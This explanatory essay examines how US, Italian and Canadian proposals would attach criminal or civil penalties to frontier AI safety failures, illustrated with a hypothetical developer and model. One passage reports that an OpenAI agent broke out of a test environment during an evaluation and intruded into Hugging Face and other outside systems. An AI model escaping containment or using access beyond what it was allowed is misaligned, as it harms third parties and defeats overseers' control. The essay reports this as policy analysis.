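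Critics also suspected OpenAI and Microsoft of wanting rules that only large companies could afford to follow. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff to guard against regulatory capture. These would make it harder for companies to influence officials but would not reduce the cost of applying for a licence. Altman's capability threshold was meant to address that cost. Later in May, he and two other OpenAI leaders wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build less capable models without "burdensome mechanisms" like licences or audits.

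Who would need a licence depends on where Congress sets the threshold and how often it updates it. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* supported licensing for advanced models like GPT-4, which was among the most capable models in 2023. Many much smaller and cheaper models have since overtaken it. A statute that fixed the threshold at GPT-4's level would now require many developers to hold licences, including some that the original proposal would not have covered. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that officials would first have to define what a licence was meant to cover.

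Open models raise a harder problem. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable AI models, compared a licence to train a model with a licence to write code, and thought that requiring one would concentrate power in a few companies. The usual reply is that a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so checks before release are most useful for open models. Both points seem to me to describe the trade-off accurately.

 

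Under the licence-based clause, a student who copied Heron's files to a public website would be as guilty as Tarnbrook. A legislature that wanted to spare the student could limit the offence to the developer, or require proof that the accused knew the model had no licence.

### From licences to "disastrous"

Support for licensing faded over the next two years. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, but the federal government later opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. The paper finds an emerging consensus around a milder requirement, that developers write and publish safety frameworks.

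Altman changed his position as well. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI software would be "disastrous" for America's lead in the technology. An agency that licenses models before release is a form of government approval, so this is hard to square with what he had told the Judiciary subcommittee two years earlier. (His 2023 proposal did apply only above a threshold, which he never specified, so he could say that he had meant it for later and more dangerous models.)

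His 2025 objection applies mainly to the licence-based design. Under the standards-based clause, Tarnbrook can release Heron the day it passes the test, and no official can delay the release. A company that fears delay more than liability should therefore prefer published standards, provided they are clear and the tests are quick.

By September 2026, developers were asking for rules again. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff wrote that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". He singled out the idea of placing independent monitors inside the companies and wanted a law requiring it of all of them. Later that month, Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act.

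In December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). This is consistent with Altman's 2025 objection, since a standard need not involve approval. The standards could also be voluntary, in which case they could not support a criminal charge.

In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition asked for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" standards set by the government rather than by the companies. It also asked for compulsory independent audits and for states to keep the power to go beyond those standards. It did not ask for licences or criminal penalties.

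### A duty to take part in testing

In September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced another proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and prohibit developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part. Violators would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation, but no prison term.

The bill would require developers to take part in testing but would not stop them from releasing a model that does badly, so it fits neither design exactly. Suppose Tarnbrook hands Heron over, the government's testers find that it gives usable help on 240 of the 1,000 pathogen requests, and Tarnbrook releases it anyway. Tarnbrook has not broken the rule, because it took part. The bill would give officials information about dangerous models and leave Congress to decide later how to use it. *AI panic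 sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced on 21 July 2026, would also create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI admitted responsibility for an intrusion into Hugging Face and other outside systems. One of its agents had broken out of a test environment during an evaluation. The agent used two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased prototype, and the company had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test.

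An offence limited to deployment would not cover an incident like that one. The prototype was still inside the company, so neither model clause would have applied to its use there. In 2023, Altman suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape, but a test required only before release may come too late to prevent such an incident.

### A crime of defying an order

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, contains a criminal offence. Its lead sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three more members from both parties. The bill followed a June draft, the Great American AI Act, which relied on voluntary federal standards and licensed outside verifiers, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation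 bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed that draft.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the government would license the verifiers who assess developers' safety arrangements, but not the models. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier to assess its arrangements continuously. The verifier would judge whether those arrangements were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

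That test is much closer to an open safety duty than to the Pathogen Standard, because two competent verifiers might disagree about whether Heron met it. Supporters see this flexibility as a strength. An article published by FAI praised the bill for not "baking detailed technical standards into law". Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, argued in an endorsement collected by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

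The argument is reasonable for supervision, where a verifier can ask for changes and a developer can make them. It is weaker as a justification for prison sentences, but the bill imposes only civil penalties for breaching these duties.

Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework that meets minimum requirements set by a new Commerce Department official. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation per day for breaches of the transparency and verification rules. The framework requirement partly resembles the standards-based design, except that each company would write much of its own standard. A company that promised more than the minimum could be penalised for conduct that would be lawful for a competitor that promised less.

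The bill's criminal offence is in a separate part on emergency orders, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons, carrying out certain acts unsupervised, such as a cyberattack, or escaping control.

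Anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order, or wilfully directs, induces or procures a violation, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum prison term is the same as for running an unlicensed nuclear reactor, an offence that also requires wilfulness. Violators could also face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

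Suppose that Heron is on sale when the Secretary learns that it can break into hospital networks.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| **10 April** | The Secretary serves a provisional order to suspend Heron, which takes effect at once |
| **20 April** | Last day for Tarnbrook to ask for an expedited hearing, which it does |
| **20 May** | Last day for the Secretary to decide the hearing |
| **22 May** | The Secretary, having rejected Tarnbrook's case, issues a final order |
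| **20 August** | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has made a new finding and renewed it |

If Tarnbrook knowingly kept Heron on sale from 11 to 20 April, it would owe up to $100 million in civil penalties for those ten days. Its chief executive could face prison if she had wilfully told staff to ignore the order. Unlike Park, she would not be guilty merely because she had the authority to prevent the violation.

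As with the licence-based clause, the prosecution would not have to prove to a jury that Heron was dangerous. Unlike under that clause, Tarnbrook can release Heron freely until the Secretary intervenes, and at the hearing the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.

Safe models are not delayed under this arrangement, and developers know exactly what they must stop doing. The Schedule does not mention hacking, but that would not matter because the definition of catastrophic risk is broad enough to include it. The drawback is that the Secretary has to discover the danger in time. To help with this, the bill requires a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to report it within 72 hours, but only the largest developers need a verifier.

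The drafters also dealt with retraining, which the bare licence-based clause leaves unclear. By default, an order covers modified versions of the model, whoever makes them, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Tarnbrook could not escape an order by retraining Heron in May and renaming it. However, the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. If Tarnbrook had already published Heron's files, a stranger who had downloaded them could probably keep using them.

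The limit on judicial review is likely to be the most contentious part. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final order replaced it. Tarnbrook's executives would therefore have to obey an order for up to 45 days, under threat of prison, before a judge could consider whether the Secretary had misread the evidence. The sponsors presumably accepted this because a catastrophe might happen during litigation, but a mistaken order would cost Tarnbrook weeks of sales.

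### Approval, standards and kill switches

According to Hashim and colleagues, US lawmakers had proposed three serious frontier AI bills by December 2026: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the licence-based design because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verifiers would test the models. The bill would in effect write into law the Trump administration's existing practice of reviewing models. Schiff introduced it on 3 December as part of what his office called a "major AI safety package", according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

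The SAFE AI Act draft is closer to the standards-based design, although it also has elements of the licence-based one. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before release or internal use, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft's sponsors are Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, who had published an outline in November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

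Testing before internal use would address the gap that the Hugging Face intrusion exposed. The draft would also let the government limit how quickly a company's models gain new capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. A standard about the pace of development would be an unusual basis for a crime, because Tarnbrook might break it by improving Heron too fast, without building anything dangerous in itself. Most of the measures would not begin for 18 months, though the Secretary would have emergency powers almost immediately.

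Hashim and colleagues describe the revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte had not formally joined, as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. Their comparison covers each bill's powers but not its penalties, so it does not show whether the revision keeps the July offence or whether releasing a model without approval under MONITOR would be a crime. If the final text of MONITOR has no criminal clause, unapproved release will be at most a civil matter under the rule from *Hudson and Goodwin*.

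Developers could face prosecution even under a purely civil licensing law, because knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is already a federal crime. If Tarnbrook hid Heron's failed pathogen tests to win approval, prosecutors could charge it with making false statements, which normally carries a maximum sentence of five years. A developer that never applied would have made no false statement and might face only a civil penalty. Licensing without a criminal clause could therefore punish some dishonest applicants more harshly than companies that ignore the system.

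Other bills would require a particular safeguard. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. A required kill switch resembles a published standard, and a court could probably tell fairly easily whether a developer had one. But developers who publish their models openly would have trouble complying, because Tarnbrook, for example, could not shut down copies of Heron running on other people's computers.

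In September 2026, Kennedy, who had asked Altman in 2023 which rules he preferred, was also planning a kill switch bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Barrett reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. A ban differs from both designs because neither a licence nor a passed test would make the model lawful. It would also need to define superintelligence precisely enough for a developer to recognise it before building it.

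The main proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | What breaks the rule | Closest design | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altman's testimony (2023)** | Working above the threshold without a licence, or failing the standards | Both | Loss of licence; nothing stated for developers who never apply |
| **Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023)** | Developing a covered model without registering or holding a licence | Licence-based | No criminal penalty stated |
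| **AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025)** | Deploying without taking part in federal testing | Compulsory testing | Fine of at least $1 million a day |
| **FRONTIER Act (July 2026)** | Breaching transparency or verification duties | Partly standards-based | Civil, up to $1 million per violation per day |
| **FRONTIER Act (July 2026)** | Violating an emergency order | Order to stop | Civil, up to $10 million per violation per day; if wilful, a crime with up to 10 years in prison |
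| **MONITOR Act (December 2026)** | Releasing an advanced model without approval | Licence-based | Criminal penalty unconfirmed |
| **SAFE AI Act draft (2026)** | Failing government standards or releasing a blocked model | Standards-based, with orders to stop | Criminal penalty unconfirmed |

### What states could still do

A federal law could also decide whether states may create either offence. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from placing new duties on AI developers in several areas, which appear to include any requirement to get approval before releasing a model. If so, California could not have passed a licence-based offence aimed at Tarnbrook. States would have kept their criminal laws on how people use AI, as long as those laws placed no duties on developers about training, testing or release.

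Senate negotiators were considering a similar trade in September 2026. Their draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan. By December, however, none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws, Hashim and colleagues noted. If one of them passed in that form, a state could add a criminal offence to a federal system that had only civil penalties.

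None of these proposals is law. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September 2026, but none had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and could add, remove or rewrite penalties when they do.

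## What do the first AI crimes based on safety duties look like?

Since 30 September 2026, Article 437-bis of Italy's Criminal Code has made it a crime to fail to take suitable safety measures for certain AI systems. Offenders can go to prison. Troccoli (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale, arrivano i primi reati specifici*, called it one of the first cases in Europe of criminal liability aimed specifically at people who develop, modify or use high-risk AI without adequate safeguards. The article does not require companies to hold a licence, and it lists no tests that a system must pass, so it is mainly an open safety duty with criminal penalties.

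Italy's new crime stems from a September 2025 law in which parliament instructed the government to create offences for failing to adopt safety measures for AI. The cabinet examined a draft on 10 June 2026, approved a revised version on 4 August and published it on 15 September as Legislative Decree 160/2026. Most of the detailed commentary discusses the unrevised June draft.

### The elements of the offence

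A prosecutor has to show that the system was high-risk. The Criminal Code does not define the term, so courts must turn to the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, explains that a system can qualify in two ways. It may be a product that EU law already requires an outside body to check, or a safety component of such a product. Or it may have a use that the Act lists, in areas such as critical infrastructure, education, hiring, policing and border control. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights, unless it profiles people. The system's purpose matters more than its owner's industry, so a factory that uses AI to filter job applicants may well be using a high-risk system.

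The Italian decree takes its definitions from the AI Act by dynamic reference, as the government's explanatory report in *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) confirms. A later EU amendment could therefore widen or narrow an Italian crime. That is less worrying than a private standards body changing the scope of a crime, but developers will have to follow amendments to the AI Act to know what Italian criminal law covers.

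The high-risk requirement probably excludes much of what concerns people in the debate on frontier models. The AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems, which are mostly classified by their particular use. If Tarnbrook sold Heron in Italy as an all-purpose assistant, and Heron gave usable help on 240 of the 1,000 pathogen requests, Article 437-bis would probably not apply. It could apply if Tarnbrook built Heron into a product that ranks patients in hospital emergency departments, because the Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use.

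Meta's *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell'AI Act*, a July 2026 submission to parliament, quotes the draft's wording for the omission offence. The offence covers anyone who fails to adopt technical safety measures that are prescribed (*previste*) for designing, training, producing, selling or professionally using a high-risk system and suitable (*idonee*) for preventing malfunctions or alterations. It also covers failing to provide human oversight.

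"Prescribed" suggests that the required measures are listed elsewhere, presumably in the AI Act, which would bring the crime closer to a standards-based offence. "Suitable", however, leaves the court to judge whether the measures were good enough. The second reading seems more likely to prevail, because the government described the conduct in its report as failing to put suitable measures in place and did not mention a prescribed list. Rinaldini takes a middle position, in which the AI Act's duties can help a court assess a company's precautions, but breaching those duties is not automatically a crime.

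The omission must also cause a concrete danger to life, personal safety, public safety or the security of the state. Italian lawyers contrast concrete danger with abstract danger, which the law presumes from the conduct. Speeding is an abstract-danger offence, since a driver can commit it on an empty road. Under Article 437-bis, the court must find that the danger actually arose, although nobody needs to have been hurt. Neither of the two model clauses requires concrete danger.

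Finally, the accused must have acted with intent or gross negligence. The government chose gross negligence so that only glaring failures of care would be criminal. It did not want to punish every departure from a technical standard in a field that changes quickly and has several overlapping sets of standards.

Article 437-bis is therefore not a strict liability offence, and is narrower in this respect than the American drug misdemeanour. It also differs from the older Article 437 of the Criminal Code, which punishes people only if they deliberately leave out equipment meant to prevent accidents at work. The text of Article 437 does not require proof of a concrete danger.

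### A hospital in Turin

Suppose a hospital in Turin buys Tarnbrook's triage product. In October, Tarnbrook updates it without testing the new version on children's records. The product ranks feverish toddlers as non-urgent for three days before a nurse notices. None of the children is harmed.

The product is high-risk, and the missing test counts as an omitted safety measure if the court decides that suitable precautions would have included it. To prove concrete danger, the prosecution would need evidence from those three days, for example that a child with suspected sepsis waited two hours because of the low ranking. If every child who came in had only a cold, there may have been no concrete danger and so no crime, even though Tarnbrook was just as careless.

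If Tarnbrook's release manager knew that nobody had tested the update on children and accepted the risk, an Italian court could treat that as a form of intent. If she forgot that the hospital treats children, the court would have to decide whether that was gross negligence. An ordinary slip in an otherwise careful process would not be enough.

The hospital's own position depends on a change the government made in August. According to Rinaldini, the final version has a separate rule for professional users of high-risk systems who intentionally fail to provide human oversight. If the hospital's managers had deliberately told nurses to follow the ranking without checking it, they could be guilty if this put patients in danger. If they had only trained the nurses badly, they would seem not to be guilty, because the rule requires intent, though that depends on how it fits with the rule on gross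 negligence.

The change makes sense because a hospital usually cannot inspect or retest the software it buys, but it does control whether a nurse looks at the patient before accepting the ranking.

### Penalties for people

In the June draft, the penalty for omitting safety measures depended on who or what was in danger. The higher range applied to danger to public safety or state security. But NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), which reports on the published decree, puts danger to public safety in the lower range.

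| Omitting safety measures intentionally | June 2026 draft | Published decree, according to NT+ Diritto |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger to life or personal safety** | 1 to 5 years | 1 to 5 years |
| **Danger to public safety** | 2 to 8 years | 1 to 5 years |
| **Danger to state security** | 2 to 8 years | 2 to 8 years |

A shorter summary of the published decree, Studio Cataldi's *IA*, also mentions a heavier penalty only for danger to state security. If both accounts are exact, the government softened the offence between June and September. The difference would matter most for AI failures that put many people at risk. For example, a faulty system at a water treatment plant might endanger a whole city without threatening the state.

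The draft made a fairly small reduction in the penalty for gross negligence, of between a sixth and a third. A grossly negligent omission that endangered one person's life could still lead to up to four years and two months in prison. In the higher range, the maximum would be six years and eight months.

Article 437-bis also contains a separate crime of altering a high-risk system, which the government explained is for outsiders with no lawful control of the system, such as a hacker who changes the triage rankings. The draft set a sentence of two to six years for endangering life or personal safety and three to ten for endangering the public or the state. It punished outsiders more severely because tampering is an active wrong. If the hacker got in through a default password that Tarnbrook had never changed, both he and Tarnbrook might have committed offences.

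### Penalties for companies

Under a separate Italian law, Legislative Decree 231 of 2001, a company can be liable for certain crimes that its people commit. The new decree adds Article 437-bis to the list. The draft set a fine of 600 to 1,000 "quotas". A court values each quota at between about €258 and €1,549, depending on the company's finances, so the fine would range from roughly €155,000 to €1.55 million.

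This is a small sum for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The AI Act's administrative fines for breaching duties on high-risk systems go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Frankfurter's worry about fines that work like a licence fee applies here, although Italy can also imprison the individuals responsible.

The other sanctions could do the company more harm. A court could suspend or revoke its permits, bar it from public contracts and subsidies, or ban it from advertising. Tarnbrook would sell the triage product mostly to public hospitals, so a ban on public contracts could end that business in Italy. The government left out the 2001 decree's harshest sanction, a ban on doing business at all, because it considered this disproportionate.

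Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* explains that a company is liable for a crime only if someone in the company committed it in the company's interest or to its advantage. Saving money on safety checks or getting a product to market sooner can count as an advantage. An isolated algorithmic error or a purely formal breach of the AI Act is not enough to make the company liable. Outsourcing the technical work does not automatically protect the company.

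Rinaldini points out that prosecutors may not need to identify the individual offender, because a company can be liable under the 2001 decree even when that person remains unknown. This could be important for AI, where dozens of engineers, suppliers and managers may have contributed to a decision. The company can defend itself by showing that it had adopted and properly implemented a compliance programme designed to prevent such crimes. Rinaldini therefore advises companies to map their high-risk systems and keep records of their controls. A developer whose systems are not high-risk may need to do little more than document that conclusion.

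### Is the offence too vague?

Meta asked parliament to rewrite the offence. It is an interested party, because it develops AI and could face prosecution if any of its systems counted as high-risk. (It reserved its position on whether any of them do.)

Meta's main objection was that nobody can know in advance which measures are "suitable". The draft did not refer to harmonised standards, the technical standards that support EU product laws, and it had no safe harbour for companies that follow the rules. Judges would therefore decide after the event what AI safety requires, and two courts might reach opposite conclusions about the same technology. Meta argued that this uncertainty breaches Article 25 of the Italian constitution, from which courts derive the principle that criminal laws must be reasonably precise. It also noted that the matching duties in the AI Act will not apply until 2 December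 2027. The EU amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, according to La Porta (2026).

Meta and the government agreed that technical standards for AI are unsettled. Meta thought this left a criminal court with no firm standard to apply, while the government thought it was a reason to keep the duty general and punish only serious failures.

The government's answer deals with part of the problem. A developer who honestly believed its precautions were enough would normally lack intent, so it could be guilty only if that belief was grossly negligent. This should protect most companies that make reasonable technical choices in good faith, but a cautious engineer still can't tell from it which precautions would be enough to avoid liability.

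Meta's point about a safe harbour seems stronger. It observed that a prosecutor could still bring a case against a company that had fully complied with the AI Act, obtained certification and put robust safeguards in place. The government said it had modelled the gross negligence rule on Article 590-sexies of the Criminal Code, which concerns health workers. But that article also protects practitioners who follow officially published guidelines, provided that the guidelines suit the patient's case. The draft AI offence adopted the gross negligence threshold without an equivalent protection for following guidelines. Something like a British approved code of practice could fill that gap.

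Meta proposed to make an omission criminal only if it breached a duty that the AI Act places on the accused. It also wanted courts to assess the danger by asking whether the accused had failed to adopt "appropriate and targeted" risk management measures under Article 9 of the Act. This would move the offence only slightly towards the standards-based design, because a judge would still have to decide what was "appropriate", which is hardly more precise than "suitable". The amendment would do more to clarify who owes which duty.

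That question also worried Meta because the draft applied to "anyone" involved in the listed stages of a system's life, whereas the AI Act gives different duties to developers, importers, distributors and users. Several companies in one corporate group might face charges over the same failure even if only one controlled the system. The government chose the listed stages to reach everyone with a safety role under the AI Act. Its August change partly addressed Meta's concern by giving professional users their own rule.

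Meta had a similar complaint about the crime of alteration. Neither the draft nor the AI Act defines "alteration", so it might cover routine software updates. The government's explanation that the crime is aimed at outsiders would give Tarnbrook a good argument if prosecutors charged it over its own update. Putting that limit in the text would be safer.

### Is prison out of proportion?

Meta also argued that prison is out of proportion to failures of this kind. The AI Act enforces its duties mainly through administrative fines, and a company that complied with it in the other 26 member states could still face prosecution in Italy. Engineers and compliance staff who feared prison might remove useful features from products sold there.

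The last of these concerns is reasonable, though Meta offered no evidence of how large the effect would be. Meta also accepted that the AI Act leaves member states some discretion over criminal law, so the absence of a crime from the Act does not show that Italy exceeded its powers.

The submission to parliament made the draft sound harsher than it was in places. It described a penalty of three to ten years for omissions as well as alterations, although the draft reserved that range for the most serious alterations. It also said that companies would face the full range of bans under the 2001 decree, but the government had left out the most severe one. It cited as one sign of disproportion a provision that complying with the AI Act does not by itself exclude liability, but that provision belongs to the decree's rules on civil claims for compensation.

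Meta raised a more basic objection, arguing that no developer can foresee every malicious use of a general-purpose system and that the law should pursue the person who misused it to cause harm. This argument has some force if a user finds an entirely new method of attack, but much less if the developer knew about the weakness and left it open. The requirements of suitable measures and gross negligence are roughly meant to distinguish between these cases.

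Rinaldini was more favourable to the offence. She stressed that missing safeguards, poor procedures or even a clear breach of regulatory duties are not criminal unless they create a real danger to an important interest, such as life or public safety. She thought the legislature was right not to criminalise every careless use of AI.

The danger requirement narrows the offence considerably. Many systems on the AI Act's list threaten people's rights more than their lives. An AI tool that unfairly rejects older job applicants may be high-risk, but it is unlikely to put anyone in physical danger. Prosecutors are more likely to use Article 437-bis for AI in areas such as medical devices, vehicles and power grids.

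However, the requirement limits how many cases are criminal without making the duty clearer. Once a real danger has arisen, the court still has to decide whether the precautions were suitable, and it will do so knowing what went wrong. Rinaldini saw this risk too, and her concern was close to Meta's. She warned that if courts read gross negligence broadly, the offence could become strict liability in practice, contrary to the constitutional principle that criminal responsibility is personal.

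### Denmark's fines

Meta presented Italy as an outlier. It told parliament that Denmark was the only other member state to have introduced criminal provisions when implementing the AI Act, and that Denmark had limited them to fines.

The comparison is weaker evidence of Danish attitudes to AI than it might appear. Most member states let a regulator impose the administrative fines that EU laws prescribe. According to the EU's data protection regulation, which also relies on such fines, Denmark's legal system does not allow them in that form, so Danish courts impose them as criminal penalties. The Danish AI fines may therefore be criminal mainly for procedural reasons. If so, Denmark has not adopted a milder version of the Italian approach, and Italy is even more of an exception than Meta suggested.

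### Canada's two offences

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have created a regulatory offence for breaching safety duties and a separate, more serious crime for knowingly or recklessly releasing a harmful system. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, ending its session.

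The regulatory offence would have applied to the people responsible for "high-impact" AI systems. They would have had to set up measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm or biased output, check that those measures worked, and tell the government if a system caused or was likely to cause material harm. Breaching any of these duties would have been an offence even if the system had endangered nobody. The prosecution would not have had to prove intent or negligence, but the accused could have raised a due diligence defence like the one in *Sault Ste. Marie*.

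A company convicted in the more serious form of proceedings could have been fined up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. Individuals could also have been fined, but not imprisoned.

The bill left it to later regulations to define which systems were high-impact and to govern how companies had to manage risk. Critics could fairly complain that parliament was being asked to approve a crime without knowing whom it covered. But the regulations could have turned the broad duty into something much closer to published standards before anyone faced a charge. Italy defined its high-risk systems more clearly but left more of the duty for the courts to define.

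The more serious crime was making an AI system available for use while knowing that its use was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm or substantial damage to property, or being reckless about that likelihood. The harm or damage also had to occur. An individual could have received up to five years less a day in prison, just below the five-year maximum at which the Canadian constitution guarantees a jury trial. A company could have been fined up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was greater. A second version covered people who released a system with intent to defraud the public and cause someone substantial economic loss, if the loss then occurred.

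| Offence | What must result | Mental state | Maximum for an individual | Maximum fine for a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Italy: intentional omission** | Concrete danger | Intent | 8 years in prison | About €1.55 million |
| **Italy: grossly negligent omission** | Concrete danger | Gross negligence | 6 years 8 months in prison (draft) | About €1.55 million |
| **Canada: regulatory offence (never enacted)** | Nothing | None, but a due diligence defence | A fine | C$10 million or 3% of global revenue |
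| **Canada: releasing a harmful system (never enacted)** | Serious harm or substantial damage | Knowledge or recklessness | 5 years less a day in prison | C$25 million or 5% of global revenue |

The Canadian bill would have treated the Turin update differently. If the triage product had counted as high-impact, Tarnbrook could have committed the regulatory offence by failing to manage the risk to children, whether or not a sick child came in during those three days. Tarnbrook would then have had to prove it had been careful. Its release manager would not have faced prison over the three days, because no child was harmed and the more serious crime would not have applied.

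That crime would have been poorly suited to rare but catastrophic risks. Suppose Tarnbrook's executives had known that Heron was likely to help someone make a biological weapon, and released it anyway. They would not have committed the more serious Canadian crime until somebody suffered serious harm, and by then an epidemic might have begun. The Italian requirement of concrete danger allows earlier prosecution, but only for high-risk systems. Heron is a general-purpose assistant, so it would probably not be one.

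## What would prosecution and defence have to prove?

Suppose prosecutors charge Tarnbrook under both model clauses for releasing Heron on 2 March without a licence. Tarnbrook's engineers ran the Pathogen Standard's test in February, and Heron gave usable help on 8 of the 1,000 requests, within the limit of 10. A government laboratory repeats the test in April and finds that Heron gives usable help on 14.

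Under either clause, the prosecution must prove that Tarnbrook deployed Heron and that Heron is a covered model.

| What is in issue | Clause | Likely evidence | What Tarnbrook might argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tarnbrook deployed Heron** | Both | Invoices, server logs, a customer's testimony | The only users were contractors, who belong to its own organisation |
| **Heron is a covered model** | Both | Training records, bills for computing | Training took fewer than 10^26 operations |
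| **Heron had no licence** | Licence-based | The Regulator's register | A licence for an earlier version covered this one |
| **Heron did not meet the standard** | Standards-based | Test results, expert evidence, the text of the standard | The laboratory tested the wrong version, ran the test badly or misread the standard |

The threshold could be harder to apply than it seems. Suppose the records show 0.97 × 10^26 operations in the main training run and 0.05 × 10^26 in later fine-tuning (extra training that adjusts a finished model). Heron is over the threshold only if "training" includes fine-tuning, which the model clauses don't specify.

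Otherwise, the licence-based trial would probably be short. An official would confirm that the register had no entry for Heron. The February test would be irrelevant to guilt, though a judge might consider it in sentencing.

### The gap between 8 and 14

The standards-based trial would focus mostly on the two test results. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on the same test. If every request had a 1% chance of getting usable help, Heron would average 10, which is the limit, but it would score 14 or more in about 13% of runs.

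A score of 14 is therefore weak evidence that Heron's underlying rate is over the limit, and the prosecution has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. Courts don't put a percentage on that standard. For comparison, a model exactly at the limit would score 19 or more in fewer than 1% of runs and would essentially never score 240.

The drafters of the standard could avoid this argument by specifying whether a single run or an average counts. If a model failed whenever a single run by an approved laboratory produced more than 10 usable answers, a score of 14 would be a breach whatever Heron's average was. But Tarnbrook could then be guilty of an offence because of one unlucky run. Averaging ten runs would be fairer but more expensive.

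The experts might also disagree about what counts as "usable" help. Suppose 6 of the 14 answers give a correct outline but get one important step wrong. If a competent biologist would spot the mistake, the answers may be usable to her but not to others, so the standard would need to specify whose abilities matter. If those six answers don't count, Heron's score is 8 and Tarnbrook has committed no crime.

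The jury could hardly decide this without seeing the answers or hearing an expert describe them. The court would have to keep dangerous material out of the public record while letting the defence examine it, which is possible but slow. The licence-based trial would not raise these problems.

### Who has to prove that a licence existed?

The prosecution normally has to prove every part of a crime, but English courts often make an exception for licences. In *Regina v Edwards* (1975), a man was accused of selling alcohol without a licence, and the Court of Appeal held that he had to prove that he had one. Lord Justice Lawton said the common law had developed this exception over centuries, out of experience and a need to be fair to both the community and defendants.

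In *R v Edwards*, Edwards's lawyer argued that the burden should shift to the accused only when the facts are peculiarly within the accused's knowledge. The police could have checked a public register for a liquor licence, just as prosecutors could check one for Heron. The court rejected the argument, so Tarnbrook could not use the existence of a register to put the burden back on the prosecution.

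The House of Lords approved *Edwards* in *Regina v Hunt (Richard)* (1987) but reached the opposite result on the facts. Police had found Hunt with a powder containing morphine. The law exempted preparations with no more than 0.2% morphine, and the prosecution had not proved how much this one contained. The Lords quashed the conviction because the powder's composition was part of the offence, so the prosecution had to prove it. They also took into account which side could more easily produce the evidence. Hunt could not easily have had the powder analysed, because the police had it.

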